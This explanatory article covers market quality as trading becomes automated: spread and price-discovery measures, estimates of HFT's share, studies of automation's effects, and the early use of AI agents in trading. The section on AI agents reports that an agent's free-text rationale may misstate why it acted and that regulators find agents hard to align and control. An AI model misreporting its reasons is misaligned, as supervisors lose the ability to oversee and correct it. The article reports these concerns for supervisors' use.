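# Market quality when most trading is automated

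## Market quality, and how much trading is now automated

Market quality is a broad term for how well a financial market works. Economists usually use it to mean liquidity and price discovery. Liquidity is how cheaply and quickly someone can trade a given amount without moving the price. Price discovery is the process by which information gets into prices. A market can do well on both for months and then fail within minutes, as in a flash crash, when prices fall very far and then mostly recover almost as fast.

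Over roughly twenty-five years, computer programs have taken over much of the trading in shares, currencies and crypto assets. In algorithmic trading, a computer program decides some or all of an order's timing, price and size. High-frequency trading (HFT) is a type of algorithmic trading that depends on very fast reactions, holds positions briefly and usually ends the day with almost none. *A new sociology of humans and machines* (2024) dates the start of HFT to the mid-1990s. A research review by staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, *Staff Report on Algorithmic Trading in U.S. Capital Markets* (2020), concluded that algorithmic trading had improved many measures of market quality in normal conditions, though some types of it may make periods of stress worse.

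Nearly all of that research concerns programs built for one purpose. General-purpose AI agents are built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. They read information, reason in text and can place orders, but they weren't designed only for trading. Many of them also run on the same few models. Because of these differences, the older findings may not all hold for them.

### The limit order book

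Trading on most exchanges runs through a limit order book, the list of standing offers to buy and sell, ranked by price and then by time of arrival. A trader who is willing to wait posts a limit order, which sets a price and stays in the book until someone accepts it or the trader cancels it. A trader who wants to deal at once accepts the best offer on the other side. The bid is the highest price anyone will pay, and the ask is the lowest price at which anyone will sell. The midpoint between them is a working estimate of what the asset is worth at that moment.

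Suppose the order book for a share holds a bid for 300 shares at 99.95, an offer of 200 at 100.05 and another of 500 at 100.06. The midpoint is 100.00. Someone who buys 200 shares pays 100.05 for each. Someone who buys 400 takes all 200 at 100.05 and another 200 at 100.06, so the average price is 100.055. A new seller who also asks 100.05 joins the queue behind the 200 shares already there and may never trade. Orders at the same price trade in the order they arrive, so speed is an advantage.

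Some crypto trading runs through automated market makers (AMMs) instead of an order book. AMMs are blockchain programs that quote prices using a fixed formula based on the assets they hold.

### Who trades

Large investors rarely send a big order to the book whole, since it would eat through the offers as the 400-share purchase did, only much further. Their brokers use execution algorithms, which cut the order into pieces. A common rule, which *Optimal Signal Extraction from Order Flow* (2025) sets out, keeps the pieces at a fixed fraction of market volume:

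Q = η × V

Here V is the number of shares that trade in an interval, η is the target participation rate and Q is the amount the algorithm trades. If η is 10% and 50,000 shares trade in five minutes, the algorithm buys 5,000. Smart order routers do a related job. *Effective Trade Execution* (2012) describes them as scanning the quotes on several markets and sending each order to the one with the best terms. In both cases a person or another system has already decided what to buy, and the program determines only how to buy it.

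A market maker continuously offers both to buy and to sell, and earns the gap between the two prices. The main danger it faces is adverse selection, the loss from trading with someone better informed or faster. For example, it may buy shares from a seller who knows that bad news is coming, and a moment later they are worth less. Some market makers have formal duties to an exchange, and others quote only when it suits them. Arbitrageurs trade on price differences between related assets, such as a share-index future and the shares in the index, which pulls the prices back into line.

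HFT firms do all of this. *A new sociology of humans and machines* describes their programs as generally acting as market makers, which is the usual view, but figures from Japan are more mixed. Japan requires high-speed traders to register, and its regulator publishes totals for their activity. According to the Financial Services Agency's *Trends in High-Speed Trading* (2025), market making made up only about 15% of the value that these firms traded in Tokyo shares, arbitrage about another 15%, and directional strategies, which are bets on where the price will go next, about 45%. The mix affects trading costs because programs that post offers tend to narrow the spread, while those that pick off other people's offers tend to widen it.

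A reinforcement-learning trader is a program that learns its trading strategy by trial and error, using its profits as feedback, rather than following one written by a programmer. It is hard to establish how many of these programs trade in live markets, but ESMA, the European Union's markets regulator, considered AI in algorithmic trading widespread enough to give it a section in a supervisory briefing.

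Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, surveyed the general-purpose kind. Early systems paired a single language model with a memory. Later ones are organized like a trading firm, with models acting as analysts, researchers, traders and risk managers that debate before the system acts. Ren and colleagues argue that existing oversight of trading programs relies on assumptions that do not hold for these agents. Supervisors expect written logic they can inspect, but an agent gives a free-text rationale that may misstate why it acted. Supervisors also expect the firm's books to be the only record of the system's state, but an agent carries beliefs between sessions in its own memory. Finally, they expect the same inputs to produce the same decision, which an agent does not reliably do. The two newer kinds of trader are already becoming harder to tell apart, because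 developers now tune language models directly on trading rewards.

### Measuring market quality

Write m for the midpoint just before a trade, p for the price of the trade, and d for its direction, with d = +1 for a purchase and d = −1 for a sale. The two basic measures of trading cost are:

quoted spread = ask − bid

effective spread = 2 × d × (p − m)

The quoted spread measures trading cost from the displayed prices. The effective spread uses the price the trader actually got, and the factor of two converts the cost of one trade into the cost of buying and then selling. In the book above, the quoted spread is 10 cents, and the effective spread is 10 cents for the 200-share purchase and 11 cents for the 400-share purchase. Effective spreads can also be smaller than quoted ones, since many exchanges allow hidden orders at better prices than the visible quotes.

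To see where the money goes, researchers look at the midpoint again some time later, often after five minutes. Call it m₅. Then:

price impact = 2 × d × (m₅ − m)

realised spread = 2 × d × (p − m₅)

and the two add up to the effective spread. Take the purchase at 100.05 when the midpoint was 100.00, and suppose that five minutes later the midpoint is 100.03. The buyer paid 5 cents above the midpoint, which is half the effective spread. Of those 5 cents, 3 are price impact: other traders have concluded, from the purchase or from whatever prompted it, that the share is worth more. The market maker sold at 100.05 something that is now worth 100.03, and keeps the remaining 2 cents. On the full spread the sum is 10 = 6 + 4. Had the midpoint risen to 100.08, price impact would have been 8 cents a share and the market maker would have lost 3, which is adverse selection in numbers.

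Those 2 cents are revenue, from which the market maker still has to pay exchange fees, staff and machines. The five minutes are a convention, and a firm that resells within a second may have earned more or less than the formula implies. The split is still useful because a fall in the effective spread alone does not show whether competition has cut into market makers' revenue or market makers are losing less to better-informed traders.

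Neither spread measures what a pension fund pays when its broker splits an order into hundreds of pieces and each piece moves the price slightly against the next. To measure that, investors compare the average price over the whole order with the midpoint when they decided to trade. The difference is called the implementation shortfall. Depth is a simpler measure, the number of shares on offer at the best prices or within a set distance of them. When the spread is narrow but there is little depth, only small orders are cheap to trade.

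Measures of price discovery and stability use the returns r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, the percentage changes in the midpoint over short intervals.

return autocorrelation = correlation of rₜ with rₜ₋₁

realised volatility = √(r₁² + r₂² + … + rₙ²)

If prices absorb news at once, one return does not help predict the next, and the autocorrelation is near zero. A positive value suggests that prices are still adjusting to news, and a negative value suggests that they overshoot and come back. Researchers prefer to use midpoints because trade prices move between bid and ask even when nothing has happened, which makes the autocorrelation misleadingly negative. Returns of +0.1%, −0.2% and +0.2% give a realised volatility of 0.3%. High volatility is not in itself a defect, since prices should move when there is news. Tracking error, the average distance between the price and the asset's true value, is a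 more direct measure, but it can be calculated only in simulations, where the researcher sets the true value, because nobody knows that value in real markets.

### How large the automated share is

The older estimates for shares are round numbers. *Phase Transitions, Renormalization and Yang-Lee Zeros in Stock Markets* (2015) gives 30% of volume in the EU and the US for algorithmic trading in 2006, and at least 60% of US volume for HFT alone in 2009. *SHIFT* (2020) cites an estimate of 85% of market volume for all algorithmic trading in 2012. The Congressional Research Service's *High Frequency Trading* (2016) puts HFT at roughly 55% of US and 40% of European share volume. Some of these estimates cover all algorithmic trading and others only HFT, so the apparent steep rise and partial fall may not reflect a real change. The Congressional Research Service also notes that neither of the two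 main US market regulators had defined HFT.

The EU directive MiFID II defines trading as algorithmic when a computer automatically determines such things as an order's timing, price or quantity with limited or no human intervention. A system that only routes orders does not count. High-frequency trading (HFT) must also use infrastructure that reduces delay, place individual orders without human intervention, and send messages at a high rate within the day.

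Turning that into a count requires choosing how to identify HFT. One option is to use message traffic. FIA's *Special report series part four algorithmic and high frequency trading* describes an ESMA proposal to set the threshold at an average of two messages a second, or 75,000 a trading day. Another is to flag accounts, so that everything a known HFT firm does counts as HFT. A third is to use trading behaviour, especially how quickly a trader cancels orders. The Paris data used in *Do designated market makers provide liquidity during downward extreme price movements?* (2026) combine labels from traders and the regulator. The exchange requires traders to mark each order as their own, a client's or part of a market-making agreement, and the French regulator adds an HFT label based on the lifetime of cancelled orders.

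In *High-frequency trading activity in EU equity markets*, Bouveret, Guillaumie and colleagues (2014) applied two methods to the same data on 100 shares from nine EU countries in May 2013 and showed how much the choice of method matters. The table shows their results alongside the Japanese regulator's figures for its registered high-speed traders.

| Market and method | Share of orders | Share of trades or executed orders | Share of value | Source |
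|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU shares, 2013, firms flagged as HFT | 58% | 30% | 24% | Bouveret and colleagues |
| EU shares, 2013, lifetime of orders | 76% | 49% | 43% | Bouveret and colleagues |
| Tokyo shares, 2024–25, registered firms | about 75% | 30–40% | about 35% | Financial Services Agency |
| Osaka futures and options, 2024–25, registered firms | about 99% | about 65% | 35–50% | Financial Services Agency |

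The gap between the two European rows comes mostly from investment banks, which supply 22 of the 43 percentage points under the lifetime method and none under the firm flag. The lifetime method looks at the fastest 10% of a firm's order cancellations and changes in a given share. If those take less than 100 milliseconds, as Markets Media explains, all of the firm's trading in that share counts as HFT, including slow orders for clients. The firm flag undercounts HFT because it misses a bank's own high-speed desk. Bouveret and colleagues therefore treat 24% and 43% as lower and upper bounds. That range is wide, but it rules out the claim that HFT was most of European trading by value. Remco Lenterman, who chaired a European association of trading firms at the time, therefore went too far when he took the study as proof that regulators' efforts to define HFT were "fruitless and foolish".

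The columns differ even more than the rows. High-speed traders cancel most of the orders they send, so the Osaka market is 99% automated by one measure and 35% by another. The shares of value can also mislead, because the Japanese regulator adds purchases and sales together. If an HFT firm were on one side of every trade, its share would be 50%.

In Tokyo, HFT accounted for between 32% and 37% of the value traded in every month from January 2024 to June 2025. Global Trading's *Japanese buyside traders seek defence against HFT* contrasts this with 17% on Eurex, but the comparison is loose because Eurex is a derivatives exchange and the 17% is the magazine's own analysis. India shows the shift to automated trading more clearly. Business Standard put algorithms at roughly 54% of the value traded in shares on the National Stock Exchange by the end of February 2025. Moneycontrol's *Co-location-based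 HFTs, global trading firms lead to 4x jump* describes a fourfold rise in the algorithmic share over a decade. Over much the same period, Mampatta reports, systems operated by dealers fell from more than 60% of share turnover to about 25%. *NSE Market Pulse June 2026* (2026) reports that trading through servers that traders keep inside the exchange's own data centre accounted for a record 43.4% of share turnover in the first months of the current financial year.

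In large share markets, high-frequency trading probably accounts for between a quarter and a little over half of the value traded, and algorithms of all kinds for more than half.

The automated share of currency trading is harder to measure, because most trades take place directly between banks and their clients and never reach an exchange. Business Standard reports that algorithms have been dominant in India's exchange-traded currency derivatives for most of a decade, but those are a small part of the currency market and a weak guide to the rest. The share is even harder to measure in crypto. Exchanges let any customer connect a program, and although a public blockchain records every trade, it lists only addresses, which could belong to a person or a machine. Trades with an AMM are automated on at least one side by design. A single percentage for crypto as a whole would be unreliable, because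 it would depend almost entirely on guesses about which accounts are programs.

### Why a rising share and falling spreads prove nothing together

In many share markets, spreads fell as more trading became automated, but much else changed in the same years, so the fall can't simply be credited to automation. Bouveret and colleagues recount that in Europe new rules took effect in 2007, trading venues began to compete, and trading in the same share spread over several of them. These changes reinforced one another. Competition between venues may have encouraged algorithmic trading, and HFT firms may have made that competition workable by linking the venues.

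Comparing different shares at a single date is no better. Bouveret and colleagues found more HFT in larger companies' shares, which tend to have narrow spreads anyway, so shares with more HFT would have narrower spreads even if HFT had no effect. The same problem can make algorithms look harmful. One market participant told Moneycontrol that algorithmic trading "thrives in volatile conditions". If volatility attracts algorithmic trading, the two would be correlated even if the trading didn't cause the volatility.

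A natural experiment is a way round this. It needs an event that raises automation in some shares and not in others, for reasons unrelated to how those shares were trading. Suppose an exchange upgrades its systems for half its shares. Their spreads fall from 10 cents to 7, while spreads in the other half fall from 10 to 9 over the same months. Then:

effect = (7 − 10) − (9 − 10) = −2 cents

The one-cent fall that both groups share would presumably have happened anyway. One real case is the New York Stock Exchange's switch to automatic quoting, which reached different shares on different dates in 2003.

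The method is valid only if the exchange did not pick shares whose spreads were about to fall for other reasons, and if the upgrade affected spreads only through the algorithms. The second condition is doubtful if the upgrade also gave human traders better information. Even if both conditions hold, the result is an estimate for one increase in algorithmic trading, in one market, with the programs of that time. The effect of adding simple algorithms in 2003 is poor evidence about going from 80% to 90% automated trading, and even weaker evidence about agents that reason in text.

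### AI agents in live trading by late 2026

The most careful count of such agents is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a joint survey with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) from October 2026. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives the main figures. Of the 196 firms that responded, 105 answered the detailed questions about agents. Of those 105, 80% used agents to support human decisions, 46% had agents that carry out actions within preset rules, and 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, where a person must approve certain actions. Only 2%, or about two firms, had agents with broad autonomy, able to start and complete actions with little human involvement at the time. A firm can appear in more than one category.

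The survey covers how banks, insurers and investment firms use agents in general, and the most common uses were office productivity and coding. At most 9% of firms used agents to place trades or planned to within a year, and the same was true of other sensitive jobs, such as starting a payment. The figures count firms rather than money, so a small insurer counts as much as a large market maker. Apart from agents, there is a great deal of older automation, in which conventional programs place orders without anyone approving each one.

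Reports from trading firms agree with the survey. *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself. *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited* (Lyudvig, 2026) reports that nearly half of the capital-markets firms in another survey use generative AI in production.

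CIO Dive cites a June report from the Cloud Security Alliance, which found that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those firms gave them autonomy. That is about 58% of all firms, compared with the Bank of England's figure of 2%. Different definitions of autonomy probably explain most of the gap. A loose definition includes agents that act within preset rules, which the UK survey found at 46% of firms.

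Firms have reasons to hold back from trading with AI agents. In the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026), the Financial Policy Committee noted that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to align and control both single agents and groups of them. Profits are also less certain than tests on past data suggest, because a language model may have read about the outcome it is supposed to predict. Ren and colleagues cite a study in which such agents' Sharpe ratios (return per unit of risk) fell by 51% to 62% in tests on periods after the model's training data ended.

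Agents have gone further outside the regulated firms, but few figures are available. Ren and colleagues report that some agents place orders with real money and that public arenas let them trade with real or simulated money. Moneycontrol reported that use of trading algorithms of any kind was still in single digits among India's retail investors, so use of AI agents must also have been low. There seems to be no count comparable to the UK survey for crypto venues or for prediction markets, where people bet on the outcome of events. An agent that trades there through an ordinary account looks much like any other customer running a program.

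## The cost of trading in ordinary times

A seller who posts an offer at 100.05 gives others the right to buy at that price until the seller withdraws the offer. If good news arrives and the share is now worth 100.20, a buyer who reacts before the seller does can still buy at 100.05, and the seller loses 15 cents. Market makers expect to lose this way now and then, so they quote a spread wide enough for their ordinary trades to cover these losses.

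Automation should make these losses smaller. A person can follow only a few shares closely, but a program can follow hundreds at almost no extra cost, along with the index futures and related shares that tend to move first. When one of those prices jumps, the program can cancel its old offer and post a new one within milliseconds, often before anyone has accepted the old one. With fewer stale quotes, the market maker loses less to adverse selection and can afford a narrower spread. How much of the saving reaches investors depends on competition. Several market makers with equally good programs will undercut one another until they have passed most of it on, but the only firm with such a program can keep a good part of it.

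Automation can also widen spreads, because programs help the traders who pick off stale quotes. If those traders gain more from the technology than market makers do, market makers have to widen their spreads. Theory alone can't determine which effect is larger.

### Automatic quotes in New York

The best-known measurement comes from *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2008), which the *Journal of Finance* published in 2011. Each stock on the New York Stock Exchange had a specialist, a market maker with formal duties. Until 2003, the specialists' clerks typed the best bid and ask into the system by hand and barely kept up. The exchange then introduced autoquote, software that published the new best prices whenever the order book changed, but let specialists keep their other privileges. The change mattered to trading programs because they require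 the current best offer to determine whether to improve on it.

The exchange switched six large, active shares to autoquote on 29 January 2003, more than 200 others over the next two months, and all the rest on 27 May. It had chosen the order in late 2002, starting with active shares of large companies and with specialists who were open to new technology. The early shares did not differ measurably from the late ones apart from size and trading activity, so the shares still waiting could serve as the comparison group.

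The researchers could not see which orders came from programs, so they measured algorithmic trading by the dollar value of trading per electronic message (an order, a cancellation or a trade report). Programs send many messages for each trade, so a lower figure means more algorithmic trading. For the largest fifth of companies, the figure fell from about $7,000 at the start of 2001 to about $1,100 at the end of 2005. Over those five years, a given share tended to have narrower spreads in months when it had more algorithmic trading. But the relationship reversed once the researchers removed changes common to the whole market, so the simple correlation does not show whether algorithmic trading narrowed spreads.

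For the rollout itself they estimated, for each share i and day t:

L = αᵢ + γₜ + β × A + δ × X + ε

L is a measure of trading cost and A is the amount of algorithmic trading. The term αᵢ accounts for permanent differences between shares, γₜ accounts for market-wide changes each day, and X stands for turnover, volatility, share price and company size. Because algorithms may be used more in shares that are already cheap to trade, the researchers used the switch to autoquote as an instrument, estimating β only from the part of the change in A that resulted from the switch. The switch clearly raised algorithmic trading in large companies, where message traffic rose by about 50%. For the estimate to be valid, the switch must also have affected costs only through algorithmic trading.

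The table gives the results of Hendershott and colleagues for 1,082 shares. Each figure is the change in basis points (hundredths of a percent) when the dollar value of trading per message falls by $100. The spreads are half-spreads, the cost of a single trade.

| Company size | Quoted half-spread | Effective half-spread | Market makers' revenue (realised) | Price impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest fifth | −0.52 | −0.18 | +0.35 | −0.53 |
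| Second fifth | −0.42 | −0.32 | +0.76 | −1.07 |
| Middle fifth | −0.43 (unclear) | −0.35 (unclear) | +1.03 | −1.39 |
| Two smallest fifths | unclear | unclear | unclear | unclear |

For the largest companies, the quoted spread fell by about 10% and the effective spread by about 5%. Spreads fell because market makers lost much less to better-informed traders, though they passed on only part of the saving (last two columns).

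"Unclear" means the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Most small companies' shares switched together at the very end, so there were hardly any others to compare them with, and programs may not have been trading them much. The study is therefore not evidence that automation fails to help in small companies' shares.

The number of shares on offer at the best prices also fell, by about 4% for the largest companies. Hendershott and colleagues calculated whether this could cancel the gain from narrower spreads. An investor whose order was just large enough to be affected by the drop would pay a 10% narrower spread on 96% of it, and would be worse off only if the spread on the last 4% were more than 240% wider. That is very unlikely for a single order, but the calculation doesn't cover an investor who sends hundreds of orders in a row.

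More accurate quotes cannot explain the fall in measured trading costs, because correcting out-of-date quotes would have raised measured costs. Suppose a new seller had asked 100.03, but the published quotes were still 99.95 and 100.05. A buyer at 100.03 would have seemed to pay 3 cents above the midpoint, when the true figure was 4. It is harder to rule out that the switch also helped human traders to quote better. Hendershott and colleagues doubt that people could have changed their behaviour enough to raise message traffic by half. This is a persuasive reason to think that algorithms sent the extra messages, but a weaker reason to think that they alone narrowed the spread.

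### Why market makers earned more

The rise in revenue surprised the researchers, who had expected competition to push it down. They explained it with a small model, which the example below illustrates. A share is worth 100.00, and its value will move twice, by 5 cents up or down each time. Traders who know the final value then arrive, willing to lose up to 3 cents to trade. Human market makers find it too expensive to follow the first move, so they quote once, at 99.90 and 100.10, the lowest and highest values the share can reach, and they break even.

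Now suppose one program can observe the first move for free. If the value has risen to 100.05, it can only end at 100.10 or 100.00, so the program can safely raise the bid to 99.97. If the value then falls back to 100.00, a seller accepts 99.97 and the program earns 3 cents. The spread has narrowed from 20 cents to 13, a trade has occurred that would not have occurred before, and market making has become profitable. A second program with the same information would bid slightly more, and competition between the two would raise the bid to 100.00 and eliminate the profit.

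On this account, revenue rose because good programs take time to build and the first ones had few rivals. Two other findings are consistent with this explanation. Specialists took part in a smaller share of trading in the largest companies, so the extra revenue probably went to other firms. The part of the spread that market makers keep also showed no consistent trend from 2001 to 2005, as one would expect if the advantage was temporary, but this is weak evidence because a time series alone has no comparison group.

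### A new market maker in Dutch shares

The New York data did not identify the firms behind the quotes. *High Frequency Trading and the New-Market Makers* (Menkveld, 2012) follows one high-frequency firm closely. Chi-X, a new exchange with low fees and fast systems, began trading Dutch shares in April 2007 in competition with Euronext. For some months it had 1% or 2% of trades. In August the firm began trading on both exchanges, and Chi-X's share jumped above 10%. The firm took part in 70% to 80% of all Chi-X trades. Spreads in Dutch shares fell by about half compared with Belgian shares, which also traded on Euronext but did not reach Chi-X until April 2008.

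The firm traded each company's shares 1,397 times a day on average, and in about four trades out of five someone else accepted its quote. Menkveld split its profit per trade as follows:

€1.55 earned on the spread, after fees − €0.68 lost on positions = about €0.88

The firm behaved much like a traditional market maker, earning the spread and losing money on its positions overall. It gained on positions it held for less than five seconds but lost on those it held for longer than a minute. A firm that made its money by picking off stale quotes would instead pay the spread and gain on its positions.

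It is harder to tell how much of the fall in spreads the firm caused. Chi-X paid a rebate to traders whose quotes others accepted, and a price war between clearing houses cut the cost of completing a trade by 50% to 60% within a year. The new exchange, the lower fees and the firm arrived close together, and there is only one such entry to study. The Belgian comparison rules out causes common to both countries but can't separate the effects of these three changes.

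### A faster connection in Stockholm

In September 2012, Stockholm's main exchange began selling a faster connection to firms that already kept their servers in its data centre, an arrangement known as co-location. The new connection cut the time between sending an order and getting confirmation by more than 20%. *Trading Fast and Slow* (Brogaard, Hagströmer and colleagues, 2015) found that mainly market makers bought it, and that trading became cheaper even for firms without co-location. The gain was small. The effective spread on a trade of 500,000 kronor fell by 2.0%, from 420 to 412 kronor. The size of trade that the market could absorb without a price change rose by 8%.

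The main reason was that, after the upgrade, the fastest firms kept quoting competitive prices on both sides even when their positions were large. A market maker that has bought a lot of shares usually lowers its bid to avoid buying more. The fastest firms presumably didn't need to, because they could count on getting out quickly. Their ability to cancel stale quotes faster was a smaller part of the reason.

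The design is weaker than that of the New York study. An earlier draft by Brogaard and colleagues compares trading in 30 large shares in the four weeks before and the four weeks after the upgrade, and the exchange changed another rule on orders between those periods. The draft also finds that traders without co-location lost more to better-informed counterparties after the upgrade, so the upgrade did not benefit slower firms uniformly.

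Replacing manual quoting with cheap, automated quoting seems to have helped liquidity a good deal, while making automated trading faster has had smaller and less consistent effects. *What do we know about high frequency trading*, a survey of the early research, concluded that liquidity had improved every time a change in market structure brought in more high-frequency trading. That conclusion is too strong for changes in speed. Brogaard and colleagues cite research finding that spreads stayed the same and depth fell after two speed improvements at Nasdaq in 2010, and a study finding that an earlier Stockholm upgrade raised adverse selection costs.

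### Why large orders may not get cheaper

All these results concern the spread on a single trade. A pension fund that splits an order into n pieces pays something closer to:

average cost per share = h + λ × (n − 1) / 2

Here h is the half-spread and λ is how far each piece pushes the price against the next one. With 100 pieces, a half-spread of 5 cents and a push of 0.10 cents per piece, the average cost is 5 + 4.95, or about 10 cents a share. If the half-spread falls to 3 cents while the push rises to 0.16 cents, the cost is 3 + 7.92, or about 11 cents. A small investor who trades once saves 2 cents a share, while the fund pays about a cent more.

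The two changes can have the same cause. When market makers revise quotes faster after each trade, they lose less to informed traders and can narrow the spread. Those traders then gain less, because the faster revisions move the price against the unfilled part of their orders.

US figures from 2005 to 2010 fit this pattern. In *High-Frequency Trading around Large Institutional Orders*, Van Kervel and Menkveld (2016) report that high-frequency trading grew from about 21% to 56% of the market. The effective half-spread was 4 basis points at both the start and the end of the period, while the cost of large orders rose from 15 to 20 basis points. They warn against reading much into these figures, and the period includes the financial crisis.

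Their main evidence comes from four large investors' records of 5,910 orders in Swedish shares. The average order was worth $1.94 million and was traded in 135 pieces over nearly four hours. The researchers matched these orders with the trades of ten large high-frequency firms. At first the firms traded against the order, selling while the investor bought, as market makers do. If a buy order lasted more than about six hours, or a sell order more than about two, the firms switched to trading in the same direction as the investor. They did not switch on days with similar prices and volumes when none of the four investors was trading.

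The average order cost 7.4 basis points. It cost 46% less when the firms traded against it by a typical amount (one standard deviation), and 169% more when they traded with it by a typical amount. These are correlations, so news that moved the price could have both attracted the firms and raised the investor's costs. But the orders that the firms joined had a more lasting effect on the price, which suggests that the firms had recognised investors with good information. Van Kervel and Menkveld came to the same view in the published version. Economists call it back-running when traders infer from the trades so far that a large order is under way and trade alongside it. Floor brokers could do it too, probably more easily, because they saw their clients' orders.

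*High-Frequency Market Making to Large Institutional Trades* (Korajczyk and Murphy, 2018) comes closer to showing cause. In April 2012 Canada began charging traders for the messages they sent, which cut high-frequency firms' message traffic by about 20%. Across about 1.2 million large trades, the fixed part of the trading cost, which is mostly the spread, rose by about 3 basis points, while price impact fell by about 15%. The two effects cancel for a trade of about $2 million, so trades smaller than that became more expensive and larger ones cheaper. This implies that price impact on a $2 million trade had been about 20 basis points, since 15% of 20 is 3. For the investors with the best trading record, price impact fell by 28%. The average large trade still cost more after the fee, so the benefit went to a minority of very large or well-informed orders.

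The Canadian data also show how market makers come to compete with a large buyer. They sell to it, which leaves them short of shares, and then have to buy shares back while the order is still running. They reversed 32.4% of a moderate position over 15 minutes when a large order was under way, compared with 21.6% ordinarily. Korajczyk and Murphy attribute two-thirds of this competition to ordinary management of positions and the rest to back-running.

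*The Cost of Exposing Large Institutional Orders to Electronic Liquidity Providers* (2023) examined large orders whose brokers sent some pieces to electronic trading firms instead of an exchange, apparently to save on exchange fees. Those pieces got lower effective spreads, but the orders as a whole cost more than those of investors who had forbidden the practice. The electronic firms seem to have detected the large orders very quickly.

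High-frequency trading does not always harm large investors. When several high-frequency firms entered the market for Canadian bond futures in November 2011, large orders there became cheaper to trade. Investors can also adapt by changing how quickly they trade. *Large orders in small markets* (Capponi, Menkveld and Zhang, 2025) treats the cost of an order as depending on both its size and the time the investor takes to trade it, with market makers adjusting to the investor's plan. Trading more slowly gives the market more time to absorb the order, but the Swedish evidence suggests that it also gives other traders more time to notice it.

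### How few firms supply the quotes

The Dutch case shows that concentrated market making is not always dangerous. Chi-X depended so heavily on one firm that its share of trades fell almost to zero on 24 and 31 December 2007, when the firm hardly traded. Yet spreads in Dutch shares did not return to their old level, apparently because other market makers had followed the firm into the market. Menkveld estimates that the firm's annual return was 9.35 times its risk, which looks like a reward for entering early, but later stressed that such ratios are very sensitive to the assumed cost of capital. Profits of that size should attract rivals, unless building the system costs too much.

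The cost of trading currencies is harder to judge. A small group of large banks and specialist trading firms supplies most prices in the main currencies, and a dealer can quote different prices to different clients. A narrow spread on a trading platform is therefore a poor guide to what a small company pays its bank. Crypto exchanges publish their order books but not who owns the accounts, so a book that looks busy may depend on two or three firms. When Alameda Research, a large market maker, failed together with its sister exchange FTX in November 2022, order books became thinner on other exchanges.

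### What AI agents would need to lower costs again

Few regulated firms let general-purpose AI agents place orders, so researchers have had no event like the introduction of autoquote from which to measure these agents' effect. The older studies suggest what such agents would need.

Market making requires speed. The Dutch market maker could replace a quote in at most 1.67 milliseconds on average. An AI agent that reasoned for one second before each change would leave stale quotes exposed about 600 times as long, and faster programs would trade against them. More realistically, the agent would set limits and a conventional program would move the quotes within them. The agent would contribute information that conventional programs handle badly, such as a court ruling or a long company filing. In the New York model, spreads narrowed because following the news became cheap enough to be worth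 doing. AI agents could narrow spreads in the same way for small companies that few people follow, where trades are further apart and a second's delay does less harm.

An agent that handled every order would need very low running costs. Hendershott and colleagues quote a Nasdaq executive who said in 2007 that there were up to 50 orders per trade. At that ratio, the €0.88 the Dutch firm made per trade comes to less than 2 cents per order, before the cost of building the system. In the smaller Dutch shares it made only €0.19 per trade, or about 0.4 cents per order. An agent that reviewed its limits every few minutes would be much easier to pay for.

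The agents' owners would also have to want to make markets, which means putting up capital and accepting losses on positions. The Dutch firm needed as much as €1.6 million per stock to cover that stock's own price risk, partly because it couldn't offset its positions on one exchange against those on the other. An agent working for a fund or a private investor has no particular reason to quote both sides. It will more often accept other people's offers, and if it does so because it has read the news better than the market maker has, spreads will widen. Agents could also raise or lower the cost of large orders. In Canada, public signals such as recent returns and an imbalance between buying and selling predict these orders, so an investor's agent can use the signals to disguise an order and a rival's agent can use them to find it.

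## How fast and how fully prices absorb information

Price discovery involves getting known information into prices quickly and finding information that nobody has yet. An example of the first is updating share prices after a jump in the future on their index. An example of the second is counting the customers in a retailer's shops before it reports its sales. Fast computers should help with the first task but may hinder the second, because research is profitable only if the researcher can trade on it before the price moves.

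### Fast traders on Nasdaq

Brogaard, Hendershott and Riordan (2014), in *High-Frequency Trading and Price Discovery*, examined how 26 high-frequency firms traded 120 US shares on the Nasdaq exchange in 2008 and 2009. Nasdaq had labelled each side of every trade as HFT or not, though it left out the high-speed desks of large banks such as Goldman Sachs. The method splits the price (the logarithm of the midpoint) into two parts:

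p = m + s

Here m is the permanent part, which changes only when the market learns something about the share's value, and s is a temporary pricing error. Suppose a pension fund's selling pushes a share from 100.00 to 99.90 without any news. The value is still 100.00, the error is −0.10, and the price should soon recover. Nobody can observe m or s directly, but changes in m last and errors fade, so a statistical model can estimate both from the path of the price. The model then relates each part to the fast firms' net purchases in each second:

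change in m = κ × unexpected HFT purchases + other news

s = φ × s one second earlier + ψ × HFT purchases + other noise

The firms tend to buy when the value is rising if κ is positive, and when the price is temporarily too low if ψ is negative. Traders who make prices more accurate should do both. The estimate of φ was about 0.5, so roughly half of a pricing error was gone after one second.

The table gives the results of Brogaard and colleagues for large companies, in basis points per $10,000 of net purchases.

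| Type of order | Trader | Permanent part (κ) | Temporary part (ψ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting others' quotes | HFT firms | +0.55 | −0.05 |
| Accepting others' quotes | Everyone else | +0.34 | −0.03 |
| Own quotes that others accept | HFT firms | −0.55 | +0.08 |
| Own quotes that others accept | Everyone else | −0.43 | +0.03 |
| All orders | HFT firms | +0.21 | −0.01 |

When fast firms accepted other traders' quotes, they pushed prices towards the share's value. They faced adverse selection on their own quotes, since others tended to sell to them just before the price fell. The first effect was larger, so overall they made prices more accurate. The pattern also held in medium-sized companies and on the most volatile tenth of days. It was unclear in small companies, where these firms did only about 18% of the trading, compared with 42% in large ones.

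The firms seem to have used public information, including market-wide price moves, order book imbalances and economic announcements. After announcements, they traded in the direction of the news when they accepted other traders' quotes, but they traded even more in the opposite direction through their own quotes, so on balance they supplied liquidity.

These are correlations, and nobody knows how the other traders would have behaved without the fast firms. The benefit may also be small, because the firms' trades predicted prices only three or four seconds ahead. Someone saving for retirement hardly benefits from a price that is correct three seconds sooner. Brogaard and colleagues accept that if the information would have become public anyway, the gain may not make up for the losses of slower traders. But some of the information might never have reached prices if these firms had not been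 competing to find it.

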